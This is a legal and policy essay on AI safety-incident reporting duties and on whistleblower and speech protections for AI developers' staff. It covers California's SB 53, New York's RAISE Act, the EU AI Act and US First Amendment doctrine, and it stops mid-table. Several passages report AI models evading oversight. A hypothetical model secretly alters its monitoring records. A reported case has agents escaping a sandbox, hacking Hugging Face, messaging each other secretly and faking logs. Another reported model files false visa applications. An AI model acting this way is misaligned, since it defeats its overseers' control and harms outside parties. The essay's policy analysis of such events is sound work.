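# Duties to report AI safety incidents and the speech rights of AI developers' staff

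## What counts as a duty to report, a protected disclosure and criticism

Outsiders seldom see the failures of AI systems. The staff who test a model are usually the first to learn that it has behaved dangerously, but they work under confidentiality agreements for companies that can dismiss them. Lawmakers have begun to require companies to report such incidents, and staff have asked for the freedom to talk about them. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a June 2024 open letter in which 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. A duty to tell one person something does not settle whether one may tell anybody else, and a badly drafted duty can leave people less free to speak than they were without it.

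Suppose a safety researcher at a large Californian AI developer reads logs and finds that a model doing routine work inside the company has altered the records staff use to monitor it, and has hidden the change. She also thinks her managers gave the model too much access too soon. Must she tell someone? May she tell someone outside the company? May she publicly call her employer careless? These questions can have different answers, and people lose jobs over the differences. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that three OpenAI safety researchers dismissed in October 2026 allege the company punished them for outspokenness or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information.

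### The five parts of a duty to report

A duty to report is an obligation, set by law, licence, contract or company policy, to give specified information to a specified recipient, with a sanction for failing to report. A full description of such a duty covers who must report, what triggers the duty, who receives the report, the deadline, and the sanction.

*California SB 53* (2025), a statute on the most computationally demanding AI models, contains all five elements. The company that trains the model (the "frontier developer") must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must report it within 24 hours to a suitable authority, such as the police. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million that fails to report faces a civil penalty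 of up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty but are not named in the penalty clause.

The altered records the researcher discovered may count as a critical safety incident under SB 53, which covers a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to provoke it, and it must demonstrate a materially increased "catastrophic risk", meaning roughly a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. If the model tampered with its records during a test designed to provoke tampering, no one has to report it to the state. If it did so unprompted but in a trivial part of the system, the company could argue that catastrophic risk had not materially increased.

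SB 53 requires the company, not the researcher, to report to the state. She may still have to tell her manager, because a company with a deadline to meet has reason to require internal reports from its staff through a contract or policy. The act doesn't define "discovering", so it is unclear whether the 15 days start when she reads the logs or when somebody senior hears about them. A cautious employer will want her to speak up the same day.

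Outside California, the law might not require anyone to report. Merken and Scarcella explain in *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026) that no general American rule requires a developer to disclose dangerous behaviour it finds in testing, unless something else, such as a data breach or an effect on investors, brings the event under an existing law.

### Protected disclosures and criticism

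A protected disclosure is a communication for which the law forbids an employer to punish the speaker, provided its subject, its recipient and the speaker's belief meet set conditions. Such a law does not require anyone to speak.

SB 53 contains a protection of this kind as well as the company's duty, but they cover different things. The protection covers a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The researcher clearly seems to qualify, though Gantt, a Harvard law student writing for the site OnLabor, points out that it is unclear which employees fit the description. Her disclosure must concern either a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act's rules for developers. She needs "reasonable cause to believe" that her information shows one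 or the other, so she keeps the protection if she makes an honest and reasonable mistake.

SB 53 protects a covered employee's disclosures only if she makes them to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The Office of Emergency Services is not on this list, although the company must send its own report there and SB 53 instructs the office to accept reports from the public. A researcher who reported to the office as a member of the public would have to look for protection in section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's older whistleblower statute, which covers reports of legal violations. Lawyers may be able to work out whether she is protected, but an employee deciding on her own whether to report might not.

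An official invitation to report is different from a duty to report. In September 2026, New York's attorney general urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a confidential portal, according to the local news site Fingerlakes1.com in *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). The alert gave workers an outside recipient for their reports but did not require them to report, and other law determines whether an employer can fire a worker who does.

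Criticism means stating a negative opinion or judgement about the employer, in private or in public, whether or not it reveals confidential facts. An employee who posts "This company is careless" is criticising it, and could do so after reading only newspaper reports. The same post might also disclose information, such as "The model altered its monitoring records on Tuesday". The distinction matters because SB 53 protects the disclosure of *information* to listed recipients. It does not protect a negative opinion published to everyone, because the opinion is not information and the public is not a listed recipient.

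### Hohfeld's distinction between duties, liberties and claims

People use the word "right" for all of this, though it covers several different legal relations. The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) distinguished them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* gives modern definitions. A person has a liberty (Hohfeld usually called it a "privilege") to do something when she has no duty not to do it. She has a claim against somebody when that person owes her a duty. The encyclopedia's example of a liberty is picking up a shell on a beach. A person with that liberty still has no claim against the next walker, who has no duty to leave the shell there for her.

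One can use these terms to test whether a duty to report contradicts a freedom to speak. Let A be the person the researcher must tell and B be anyone else.

1. A duty to tell A means that she must tell A.
2. A liberty to tell B means that she has no duty to refrain from telling B.
3. To contradict the liberty to tell B, one would need a duty *not* to tell B.
4. A duty to tell A is a duty to do a different act, and no duty not to tell B follows from it.

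A person can have a duty to report to an authority and still be free to criticise it. The duty to report information necessarily removes only the freedom to withhold that information from the authority. Taxpayers, for example, must declare their income to the tax office but may complain about the office to anyone.

This argument shows only that the idea of a reporting duty contains no contradiction. Employees who owe such a duty may still not be free to talk, because a confidentiality agreement imposes exactly the duty not to tell B that step 3 describes. An agreement with no exceptions also forbids an employee to tell A. If a statute then requires her to tell A, she has two duties that she cannot both perform, and the law has to determine which one takes priority.

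A liberty can also be worth very little by itself. Suppose no rule forbids the researcher to call her employer careless. Her employer may be equally free to dismiss her for it. What she wants is the liberty together with a claim that the employer not punish her for using it, and that pair is what makes a disclosure "protected". Here is her position under SB 53, assuming that she is a covered employee with reasonable cause for her belief and has signed an ordinary confidentiality agreement:

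| What she does | Duty to do it? | Liberty to do it? | Claim against punishment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her manager about the altered records | None under SB 53; probably yes under company rules | Yes | Yes |
| Tells the state Attorney General | No | Yes; the developer may not use a contract to prevent it | Yes |
| Gives the logs to a journalist | No | No, because of the agreement | None under SB 53 |
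| Posts that the company is careless, with no confidential facts | No | Yes, unless she has signed a non-disparagement clause | None under SB 53 |

Hohfeld's scheme also includes powers, which are abilities to change somebody's legal position, and immunities against such changes. When the researcher signs a non-disparagement clause (a promise not to speak ill of the company, even truthfully and from public facts), she uses a power to give up a liberty. Legislators can take that power away. Bullock and Arnold's *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025) describes the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US bill under which nobody could waive the Act's protections by contract. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that the bill was still pending in November 2026.

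### Employment at will and the duty of loyalty

The last column of the table has gaps because employment nearly everywhere in the United States is at will by default. Under the State of California's *CA Labor Code § 2922* (2024), this means either side may end a job of no fixed term on notice to the other. The employer needs no good reason, so it may dismiss the researcher because business is slow, because it dislikes her manner, or because she embarrassed the company on social media, unless another rule forbids that reason.

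An engineer also has duties to the company she works for. The law treats employees who act for their employer as agents, meaning people who act on behalf of another (the principal). LibreTexts' *Duties of Agents and Principals* lists agents' duties, which include loyalty, obedience to instructions that are neither illegal nor unethical, protecting confidential information, and informing the principal of all material facts that affect its interests. Boise State University's *Duties and Stakeholder Theory* explains that the law imposes an agent's fiduciary duties, the special duties of someone trusted with another's affairs, even where the contract does not mention them. These textbook lists cover all kinds of agents, including brokers, and how strictly they apply to a junior engineer is open to argument.

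The duty to inform and the duty of confidentiality apply even without AI legislation. Under these duties, the researcher should tell her employer about the altered records, since they are surely material to its interests, but nobody else. Reporting them internally is part of her loyalty to her employer, while disclosing them to outsiders looks like a breach of it.

Whistleblower laws are exceptions to this default. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* justifies them as a small interference with freedom of contract that serves the public's interest in enforcing the law. No federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers in general. Congress has passed separate protections for particular industries and subjects, such as railways and food processing, and states have added their own. Judges have made exceptions too. In *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield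 Co.* (1980), the Supreme Court of California held that an employee dismissed for refusing to break the law at the employer's request may sue for wrongful discharge. But judge-made protection varies from state to state, and the Institute warns that employees often cannot predict whether it will cover them, even with a lawyer's help.

These are exceptions to employment at will, which still applies to whatever they don't cover. Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose safety test shows that a new model, with some coaxing, can plan and carry out cyberattacks that cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. The company adds flimsy safeguards, releases the model and misrepresents the test results in public. An employee tells a government agency in confidence and loses her job. Bullock and Arnold doubt that she would have any legal recourse, because it is far from clear that the company broke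 a law.

They wrote before SB 53 passed, and the statute helps her less than one might expect. Tens of millions of dollars is far below the $1 billion threshold, so the danger itself would qualify only if the attacks threatened more than 50 people with death or serious injury. She would have a better argument based on the company's false statements. SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and forbids large developers from making them about compliance with their own published safety frameworks. If the company's claims about its testing broke either rule, she could report that. Because the exceptions are so narrow, her protection would, oddly, depend on the press release rather than the cyberattacks.

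Many other countries require employers to justify a dismissal by default. In Britain an employer must have a fair reason, such as misconduct, incapacity or redundancy, once the employee has served a qualifying period. German law, outside the smallest firms and after six months' service, requires a reason relating to the employee herself, her conduct or the needs of the business. A tribunal can reject the employer's reason for dismissing the researcher, which gives her a real advantage. Criticism can still put her job at risk, since a serious breach of confidence or loyalty can itself justify dismissal. SB 53 gives similar protection in a narrower set of cases. Once a covered employee shows that her protected disclosure contributed to the dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

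### Four points of conflict

If a duty to report and a freedom to criticise are logically compatible, any conflict between them must come from how reporting duties work in practice, alongside contracts, courts and colleagues. This conflict can arise at four points.

1. The duty names one recipient, and confidentiality bars all others. The researcher tells her safety lead, the lead files a report, and nothing changes. She has done what she had to do, and her agreement forbids her to do more. The company can even point to the internal channel as proof that she needed no other.

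2. Reporting becomes part of the job and loses protection. Some American rules give less protection to duty speech, the statements that an employee makes as part of her work, than to the same words from someone who had no obligation to say them. If so, a policy that makes every safety worry a required report could cost her a claim that she would have had as a volunteer.

3. Past silence becomes punishable, so late criticism incriminates the critic. Suppose she saw the altered records in March, kept quiet, and changed her mind in September. If she owed a duty in March, then her public criticism is also a confession. SB 53 spares her this by placing its duty on the company, but a company policy that places the duty on staff brings the problem back.

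4. Colleagues stop confiding. An engineer with a half-formed worry might like to try it out on her over lunch. If he knows that she must pass on whatever he tells her, with his name attached, he may decide to talk about something else. His legal position is just what it was before, so a stronger law against retaliation may not bring the conversation back.

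## Who must report an AI safety incident today

The AI incident laws of California, New York and the European Union require companies to report incidents. None of them requires the researcher who found the altered monitoring records to tell the government anything. California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a "person" who trains a frontier model, but statutes ordinarily use that word to include companies, and an individual would have the duty only if she paid for an enormous training run. General criminal law also seldom punishes silence alone. For example, the federal offence of misprision of felony requires an act of concealment as well as a failure to report the crime.

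The company's duty still matters to staff. Someone inside has to notice an incident and pass it up before the company can report it. A company that fails to make a required report has broken the law, and an employee can report that violation to the authorities with legal protection. How often employees will have such a violation to report depends on how the statute defines an incident.

### What SB 53 requires

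The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Fine-tuning and other later training count towards the total, and a developer that has started a run meant to pass the line comes under the act before the model is finished. If the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has extra duties, such as publishing a safety framework. Developers of both sizes must report critical safety incidents, of which there are four kinds:

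1. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts), or their alteration or theft, if death or bodily injury results.
2. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model, if it causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model's deception of its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

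The second and fourth kinds depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. The harm must include more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It must also come from a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

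Only the fourth kind covers incidents that have not yet caused harm. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report it under SB 53 until someone was hurt.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written in the bill's final week, lists the concessions legislators made to the bill's opponents. Legislators limited certain categories of incident to those that actually cause harm, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

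A developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but the report can be very brief. It gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The developer does not have to explain the cause. It may amend the report if it learns more, but it does not have to.

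The public will not see these reports, because the act exempts them from California's Public Records Act. The Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General may pass them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing the risk to trade secrets and security. CalMatters (2025) notes that even legislators may receive copies with passages blacked out as trade secrets. From 1 January 2027, the office must also produce a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated figures. That report could show how many incidents developers reported but not which developers reported them, so an employee could not easily check whether her own company's incident was included.

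Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, and the amount depends on the severity of the violation. The maximum is $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to be subject to it.

### The Hugging Face breach

The duty's first big test came in July 2026. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how OpenAI was measuring its models' ability to hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks and confined them to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was a service for fetching software packages. The models found an unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools, might have the answers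 to the hacking test, and broke into its systems using stolen credentials, among other means. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own and disclosed it on 16 July. Days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack.

On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office later told the site that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Neither official went through the four kinds of incident, so we go through them here.

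*Stolen or altered weights.* The breach clearly does not fit this category. The agents got into a production database, but no account of the breach mentions a frontier model's weights, and nobody was physically hurt.

The breach was much too small to count as a *catastrophic risk come true*, although it was the right kind of event, since it was a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and the models had evaded their developer's control. KQED reported that it was still unclear whether the agents had taken any customer or partner data, and nothing in the reported facts suggests damage near $1 billion. Even if the attack revealed a risk of something far larger, that risk has not come true.

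*Loss of control.* In ordinary language this is a textbook case. Under SB 53 it fails for want of an injury.

The answer is much less clear for deception of the developer, because no injury is needed. According to Mission Local's summary of its findings, the research nonprofit METR reported that the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the shared message board and 700 joined the attack. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI wrote, in an article that Common Dreams quotes, that the agents "took steps to hide their behavior" from OpenAI's staff.

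OpenAI could make three replies. The first is that the agents were hiding from an automated scoring system that might have caught them cheating, not from the company's safety monitoring. The difference is small, because OpenAI built the scorer to find out what its models were doing.

OpenAI could also point to the exception for evaluations. KQED describes SB 53 as expressly excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception aimed at the developer's controls or monitoring. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking. Breaking out of a sandbox is arguably a form of hacking, but faking the logs is not obviously one.

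OpenAI's best reply concerns the last condition, that the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. The act gives no baseline for measuring the increase, and a reasonable official could decide either way. When hundreds of agents coordinate an unsupervised attack on a real company, a billion-dollar attack looks more likely than it did the week before. But the agents were looking for test answers, and their behaviour with the filters off may reveal little about the risk from the same models in ordinary use.

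So California was right about the first three kinds of incident, and its position on the fourth is defensible but far from the only possible one. Snow also gave his view before late August, when METR published the evidence that matters most to the fourth kind. Attorney General Rob Bonta, the only person who can sue for penalties under the act, has since announced an investigation into the attack.

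If the breach was reportable, OpenAI probably missed the deadline unless it filed a report confidentially. Counted from its July announcement, the 15-day deadline passed in early August. The company has acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May, so a strict reading of "discovering" could put the deadline earlier.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local he believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach if Governor Newsom had not vetoed it in 2024. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Because reports are confidential and the threshold for reporting is high, an outsider cannot tell a company that has had no reportable incidents from one that has concealed them.

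The public disclosure of the Hugging Face breach is weak evidence that companies will report serious incidents voluntarily. Hugging Face disclosed it first, and OpenAI set the terms of the outside investigation. METR and Redwood Research, another AI research organisation, agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards had been or how well it had investigated and repaired the failure. OpenAI also limited them to events from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the irregular activity in May. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, notes that the public has learned of recent incidents through researchers, breached companies, government evaluators and developers' own announcements. It treats this as evidence of gaps in existing reporting laws.

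### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide METR published for staff at AI developers, describes it as quite similar to SB 53, with two main differences: developers must report within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and their safety frameworks must go into more detail. A shorter deadline gives a company less time to decide whether an incident counts, so it has more reason to make staff escalate everything immediately. The shorter deadline would not help with incidents outside the definition.

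The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold, which Kodama and Chen put at 10^25 operations for models deployed in the EU, a tenth of California's, though the European AI Office can grant waivers. The act requires providers of such models to report serious incidents, and a Code of Practice gives more detailed rules for companies that sign it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed. Meta declined and must show by other means that it complies with the act. The European Commission expected signatories to follow the code from August 2025, and its power to enforce the act's rules for these models began in August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large developer, that maximum is far higher than any fine California can impose.

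| Rules | Incident | Deadline for the company |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| RAISE Act | Safety incident, defined much as in SB 53 | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption to critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
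| EU Code of Practice | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach, according to GovAI. As the table shows, the code lists a serious cybersecurity breach as a separate category that requires neither a death nor a billion dollars in damage. An autonomous break-in at another company fits that category fairly well, which may be why OpenAI reported it.

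OpenAI could have disputed this too. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and one of the models involved was a pre-release model. But GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, and KQED's account does not describe it as pre-release. A company can notify a regulator without conceding that it had to, and with enforcement about to begin, a cautious lawyer would have advised sending the notice anyway.

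European reports must also contain much more than Californian ones, which can be a single paragraph drafted by a lawyer. A signatory must send updates at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must set out the chain of events, the root cause and any corrective measures, and the company must keep its documentation for at least five years. Analysing the root cause requires input from the engineers who were there, and the analysis may record their mistakes.

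The European rules still leave the investigation to the company. GovAI points out that they do not require an independent external inquiry, or require developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

### The federal government

Congress has not passed a general duty to report AI incidents. In September 2026 the broadcaster CNA described the federal and state rules that might still apply to one. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors, but this rule does not apply to privately held developers. All 50 states require companies to notify people whose personal data a breach has exposed. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives consumers about the safety of its products. None of these rules would cover the altered monitoring records, which exposed no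 personal data and harmed no consumer.

A bill before Congress would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". The Office of Rep. Lieu describes legislation that would let the Department of Homeland Security intervene when a model takes a risky action its developer did not intend. A Senate proposal would impose a duty of care, under which the Commerce Department could demand evidence that companies are taking precautions against harm. All three proposals also address companies.

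In early August, White House officials showed industry representatives a framework for overseeing advanced models but did not let them scan or photograph it. The framework had no process for reporting incidents publicly, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Two months later, the administration took a harder line after Anthropic told the government what its models had been doing. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that a model Anthropic was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. Another false submission, a tip about a homicide, went to the Philadelphia police. The State Department processed none of the applications, and an official said nobody had hacked its systems.

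On 9 October the leaders of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a body set up to oversee advanced AI, responded in a statement that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair the harm. They said that doing so "is not optional" and called it "a critical national security obligation".

The statement lacks most parts of a duty to report, though it is worded like one. It identifies who must report (all the AI companies) and when (immediately), but does not define an incident. Taken literally, "incidents involving their models" would include every wrong bus time a chatbot gives someone. The Force told Anthropic to be transparent with the affected bodies and the public, but named no office to which other companies should report. Curi and colleagues note that the statement left enforcement and penalties unclear. The statement also cites no statute,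 and an executive body generally needs authority from Congress to impose a legal duty on private companies.

A sensible company would comply anyway. Andrew Ferguson, a co-chair of the Force, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which might scrutinize the safety claims of a developer that hides an incident. But this pressure is political and can stop when the administration's priorities change.

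SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent, and developers could then follow it instead of California's rules. The October statement would be hard to designate because it doesn't define an incident. Its deadline, "immediately", is stricter than SB 53's 15 days, but without a definition there is no standard to compare.

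### What a company's duty means for its staff

A company discovers an incident through its people, sometimes after its monitoring software alerts them. The general law of agency usually treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their duties, if the information is material to those duties. A court applying this rule to SB 53 might hold that the 15 days began when the researcher read the logs, even if she told nobody for a month. Her silence could put the company in breach of the act, though she would not be in breach herself. This gives the company another reason to adopt a strict internal reporting rule.

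A large developer's safety framework can give such a rule legal force against the company. SB 53 requires the developer to describe in its framework how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and to follow that framework. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that a senior safety officer will review every suspected case of a model deceiving its overseers. If a manager suppresses a researcher's report of such a case to avoid delaying a release, the company has violated the act, even if the incident falls below the reporting threshold. The fine is the same, up to $1 million. Companies therefore have a reason to describe their procedures in general terms.

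Failing to report also violates SB 53, which protects covered employees who disclose the violation to the Attorney General, among others. Kodama and Chen point out that California's older whistleblower statute similarly protects every employee in the state, including those with no responsibility for risk. If a company fails in its duty to report, its employees can therefore lawfully tell the authorities.

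The narrow definition of an incident also limits the protection for staff who report. Suppose another developer's agents break into another company next year, the developer's managers keep it quiet, and one of its engineers wants to report the silence as a violation. She needs reasonable cause to believe that the silence is a violation, but state officials have already said publicly that a very similar attack was not reportable. She could still argue that the attack was the fourth kind of incident, particularly if the agents faked their logs. But by setting a high threshold for companies, the officials have weakened her position too, probably unintentionally. The White House statement will not help her much, because California's older statute protects reports that an employer has broken a statute, rule or regulation, and a press statement is none of those.

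An employee might do better to report the danger itself than the company's silence. A covered employee may tell the Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk before any incident has occurred. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* observes that nothing in the act requires the company to report such a danger to the Office of Emergency Services. Some of the most useful warnings therefore depend on employees volunteering them.

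GovAI recommends closing part of this gap by requiring companies to report near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. This requirement would clearly have covered the Hugging Face breach. GovAI also recommends independent investigations of serious cases, rules on what data developers must preserve, and trials of a "safe harbour" to encourage candid and early reports.

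These changes would make companies depend even more on their staff to notice incidents. A death is hard to overlook, but a near miss may be visible only to an engineer who happened to read the right log, and she may be the one who misconfigured the sandbox. A safe harbour that protects the company from the regulator would not, by itself, stop the company from punishing her.

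## What the First Amendment protects and what it leaves to employers

The First Amendment forbids the government to abridge the freedom of speech. An AI laboratory is not part of the government, so an American laboratory usually doesn't violate the amendment when it dismisses someone for criticising it. The amendment prevents officials from fining a researcher for posting that her employer is careless, but it doesn't prevent the employer from dismissing her for the post.

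### The state-action rule

Lawyers call this limit the state-action rule, and the Supreme Court applied it strictly in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck*, a 2019 case about public-access television. According to a summary by FIRE, a free-speech organisation, New York State requires cable operators to set aside channels for the public, and New York City had picked a private non-profit to run Manhattan's. The non-profit suspended two producers who had made a film criticising it, and they sued. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the non-profit was not a state actor, so the First Amendment did not bind it.

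The Court compared the city's choice of an operator for public access channels to a government licence or contract, according to Justia's *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019). Neither a licence nor a contract makes a private body a state actor unless the body performs a function that traditionally only governments have performed. Extensive regulation doesn't automatically make it one either. An AI developer may therefore sell models to the Pentagon and file incident reports under SB 53 without owing its staff any First Amendment rights.

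The opinion makes an exception where the government compels a private body to act or acts jointly with it. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private parties into punishing speech on the government's behalf. If a White House official threatened to cancel a developer's contracts unless it dismissed a researcher who had criticised the administration, the researcher would have a good claim against the official. But most companies that dismiss a critic do so for their own reasons.

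European human rights law, unlike the First Amendment, requires courts to weigh a private employee's freedom of expression against the employer's rights. In *Heinisch v. Germany* (2011), a Berlin nursing-home company had dismissed a nurse who filed a criminal complaint about its understaffing, and the German courts upheld the dismissal. The European Court of Human Rights held that Germany had violated her freedom of expression because its courts had failed to strike a fair balance between her rights and the company's.

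### Critics who work for the government

Public employees can bring a First Amendment claim against their employer because their employer is the state. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), an Illinois school board had dismissed a teacher for a letter to a newspaper criticizing how the board raised and spent money. The Supreme Court weighed his interest, as a citizen, in commenting on matters of public concern against the board's interest in running its schools efficiently. He won, even though some of his figures were wrong, because he had not knowingly or recklessly made false statements and the letter had not hindered his teaching.

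*Connick v. Myers* (1983) shows how an employee's case can largely fail before a court weighs her speech against her employer's interests. Sheila Myers, an assistant district attorney in New Orleans, objected to a transfer and sent her colleagues a questionnaire about office morale, confidence in supervisors and pressure to work on political campaigns. Her boss fired her. The Supreme Court sided with him 5–4, treating nearly all the questions as an office grievance. It found that only the question about campaigns touched on a matter of public concern, and that this was not enough to outweigh the disruption he feared.

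A court first asks whether the public employee spoke as a citizen on a matter of public concern, looking at the content, form and context of her speech. Under *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), statements made as part of the job generally fail this test. The court then weighs her interest in speaking against the employer's interest in efficient public service. She must also show that her speech was a substantial reason for her dismissal. The employer can still win by showing that, more likely than not, it would have dismissed her anyway, which is easier than meeting SB 53's "clear and convincing" standard.

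This test could cover researchers at public universities, staff of California's Office of Emergency Services, and evaluators at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests advanced models. If an evaluator wrote in a newspaper that her office was passing dangerous models after a day's testing, she would plainly be addressing a matter of public concern. If she complained that a rival team got the better computers, she would be in Myers's position. The government's best argument against protecting the newspaper article would be that developers lend models to the office voluntarily and might stop if its staff criticised them in public. A court could find that persuasive. Federal employees must also usually pursue such claims through civil service procedures, because the Supreme Court refused in *Bush v. Lucas* (1983) to let them sue their superiors for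 damages.

The Supreme Court extended the *Pickering* test to government contractors in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a case about a rubbish haulier who had criticised the county that hired him. An AI company with a federal contract can rely on that ruling if officials cancel the contract because the company criticised them, but its employees can't use it against the company.

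### State laws that reach private employers

Some states give private employees some of the speech protection that the Constitution does not provide, and Connecticut's law is unusually broad. Section 31-51q of its General Statutes makes any employer, public or private, liable for disciplining or dismissing an employee for exercising her First Amendment rights or the equivalent rights in the state constitution. She can recover damages, including punitive damages, and her legal fees.

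The protection ends if the employee's speech substantially or materially interferes with her job performance or her working relationship with the employer. This could be a large exception for critics, because few managers work comfortably with someone who has publicly called them reckless, and an employer could try to use its own anger as evidence of a damaged relationship. The speech must also concern a public matter rather than a private grievance. An employee who sues without substantial justification may have to pay the company's legal fees.

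For safety staff, the most encouraging Connecticut case is *Trusz v. UBS Realty Investors* (2015). The head of a valuation unit had told his managers that the company had got property values wrong and owed its investors an explanation, and he alleged that it dismissed him for this. Connecticut's Supreme Court held that the state constitution can protect speech made as part of the job when it concerns serious wrongdoing or threats to health and safety. A researcher's report that a model deceived its overseers would fit that description well, but the ruling would not protect a researcher who works in California.

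Sections 1101 and 1102 of California's Labor Code protect political activity rather than speech in general. Section 1101 bars employers from making or enforcing rules that control employees' politics, and section 1102 bars them from using the threat of dismissal to influence employees' political action. In *Gay Law Students Association v. Pacific Telephone* (1979), the California Supreme Court interpreted "political activity" to include promoting a cause as well as a candidate.

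In September 2024, more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies publicly urged Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047. That is political activity on any ordinary reading. A post that says only "This company is careless" is probably not. A researcher who adds that the Legislature should therefore require outside audits is safer, because she has a much better argument that her post is political activity.

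Even then, she has to prove that the company acted because of her politics. It may say it dismissed her for disclosing confidential information or neglecting her work, which sections 1101 and 1102 do not protect. An isolated dismissal also may not establish the "rule, regulation, or policy" that section 1101 requires, although it can be evidence of one if it warns other employees not to support the same cause.

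### When the government makes a company speak

The same amendment that gives the researcher so little against her employer gives the employer a possible defence against a duty to report. A company that wanted to challenge such a duty could argue like this:

1. A law that makes a company say something regulates the company's speech.
2. Courts apply strict scrutiny to such a law unless the speech is commercial.
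3. A company's judgement of how dangerous its models may become is not commercial speech.
4. Laws rarely survive strict scrutiny.
5. So a law that compels the judgement is probably unconstitutional.

In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina requirement that professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of past donations had reached the charities, even though the information was factual and donors might well have wanted it. The Court added that the state could require fundraisers to file the figures and then publish them itself. On that reasoning, a duty to file facts with an agency is easier to defend than a duty to tell them to the public.

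The exception in step 2 covers commercial speech, which courts define roughly as speech that proposes a transaction or bears closely on one. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three levels of review:

| Test | What the government must show |
|---|---|
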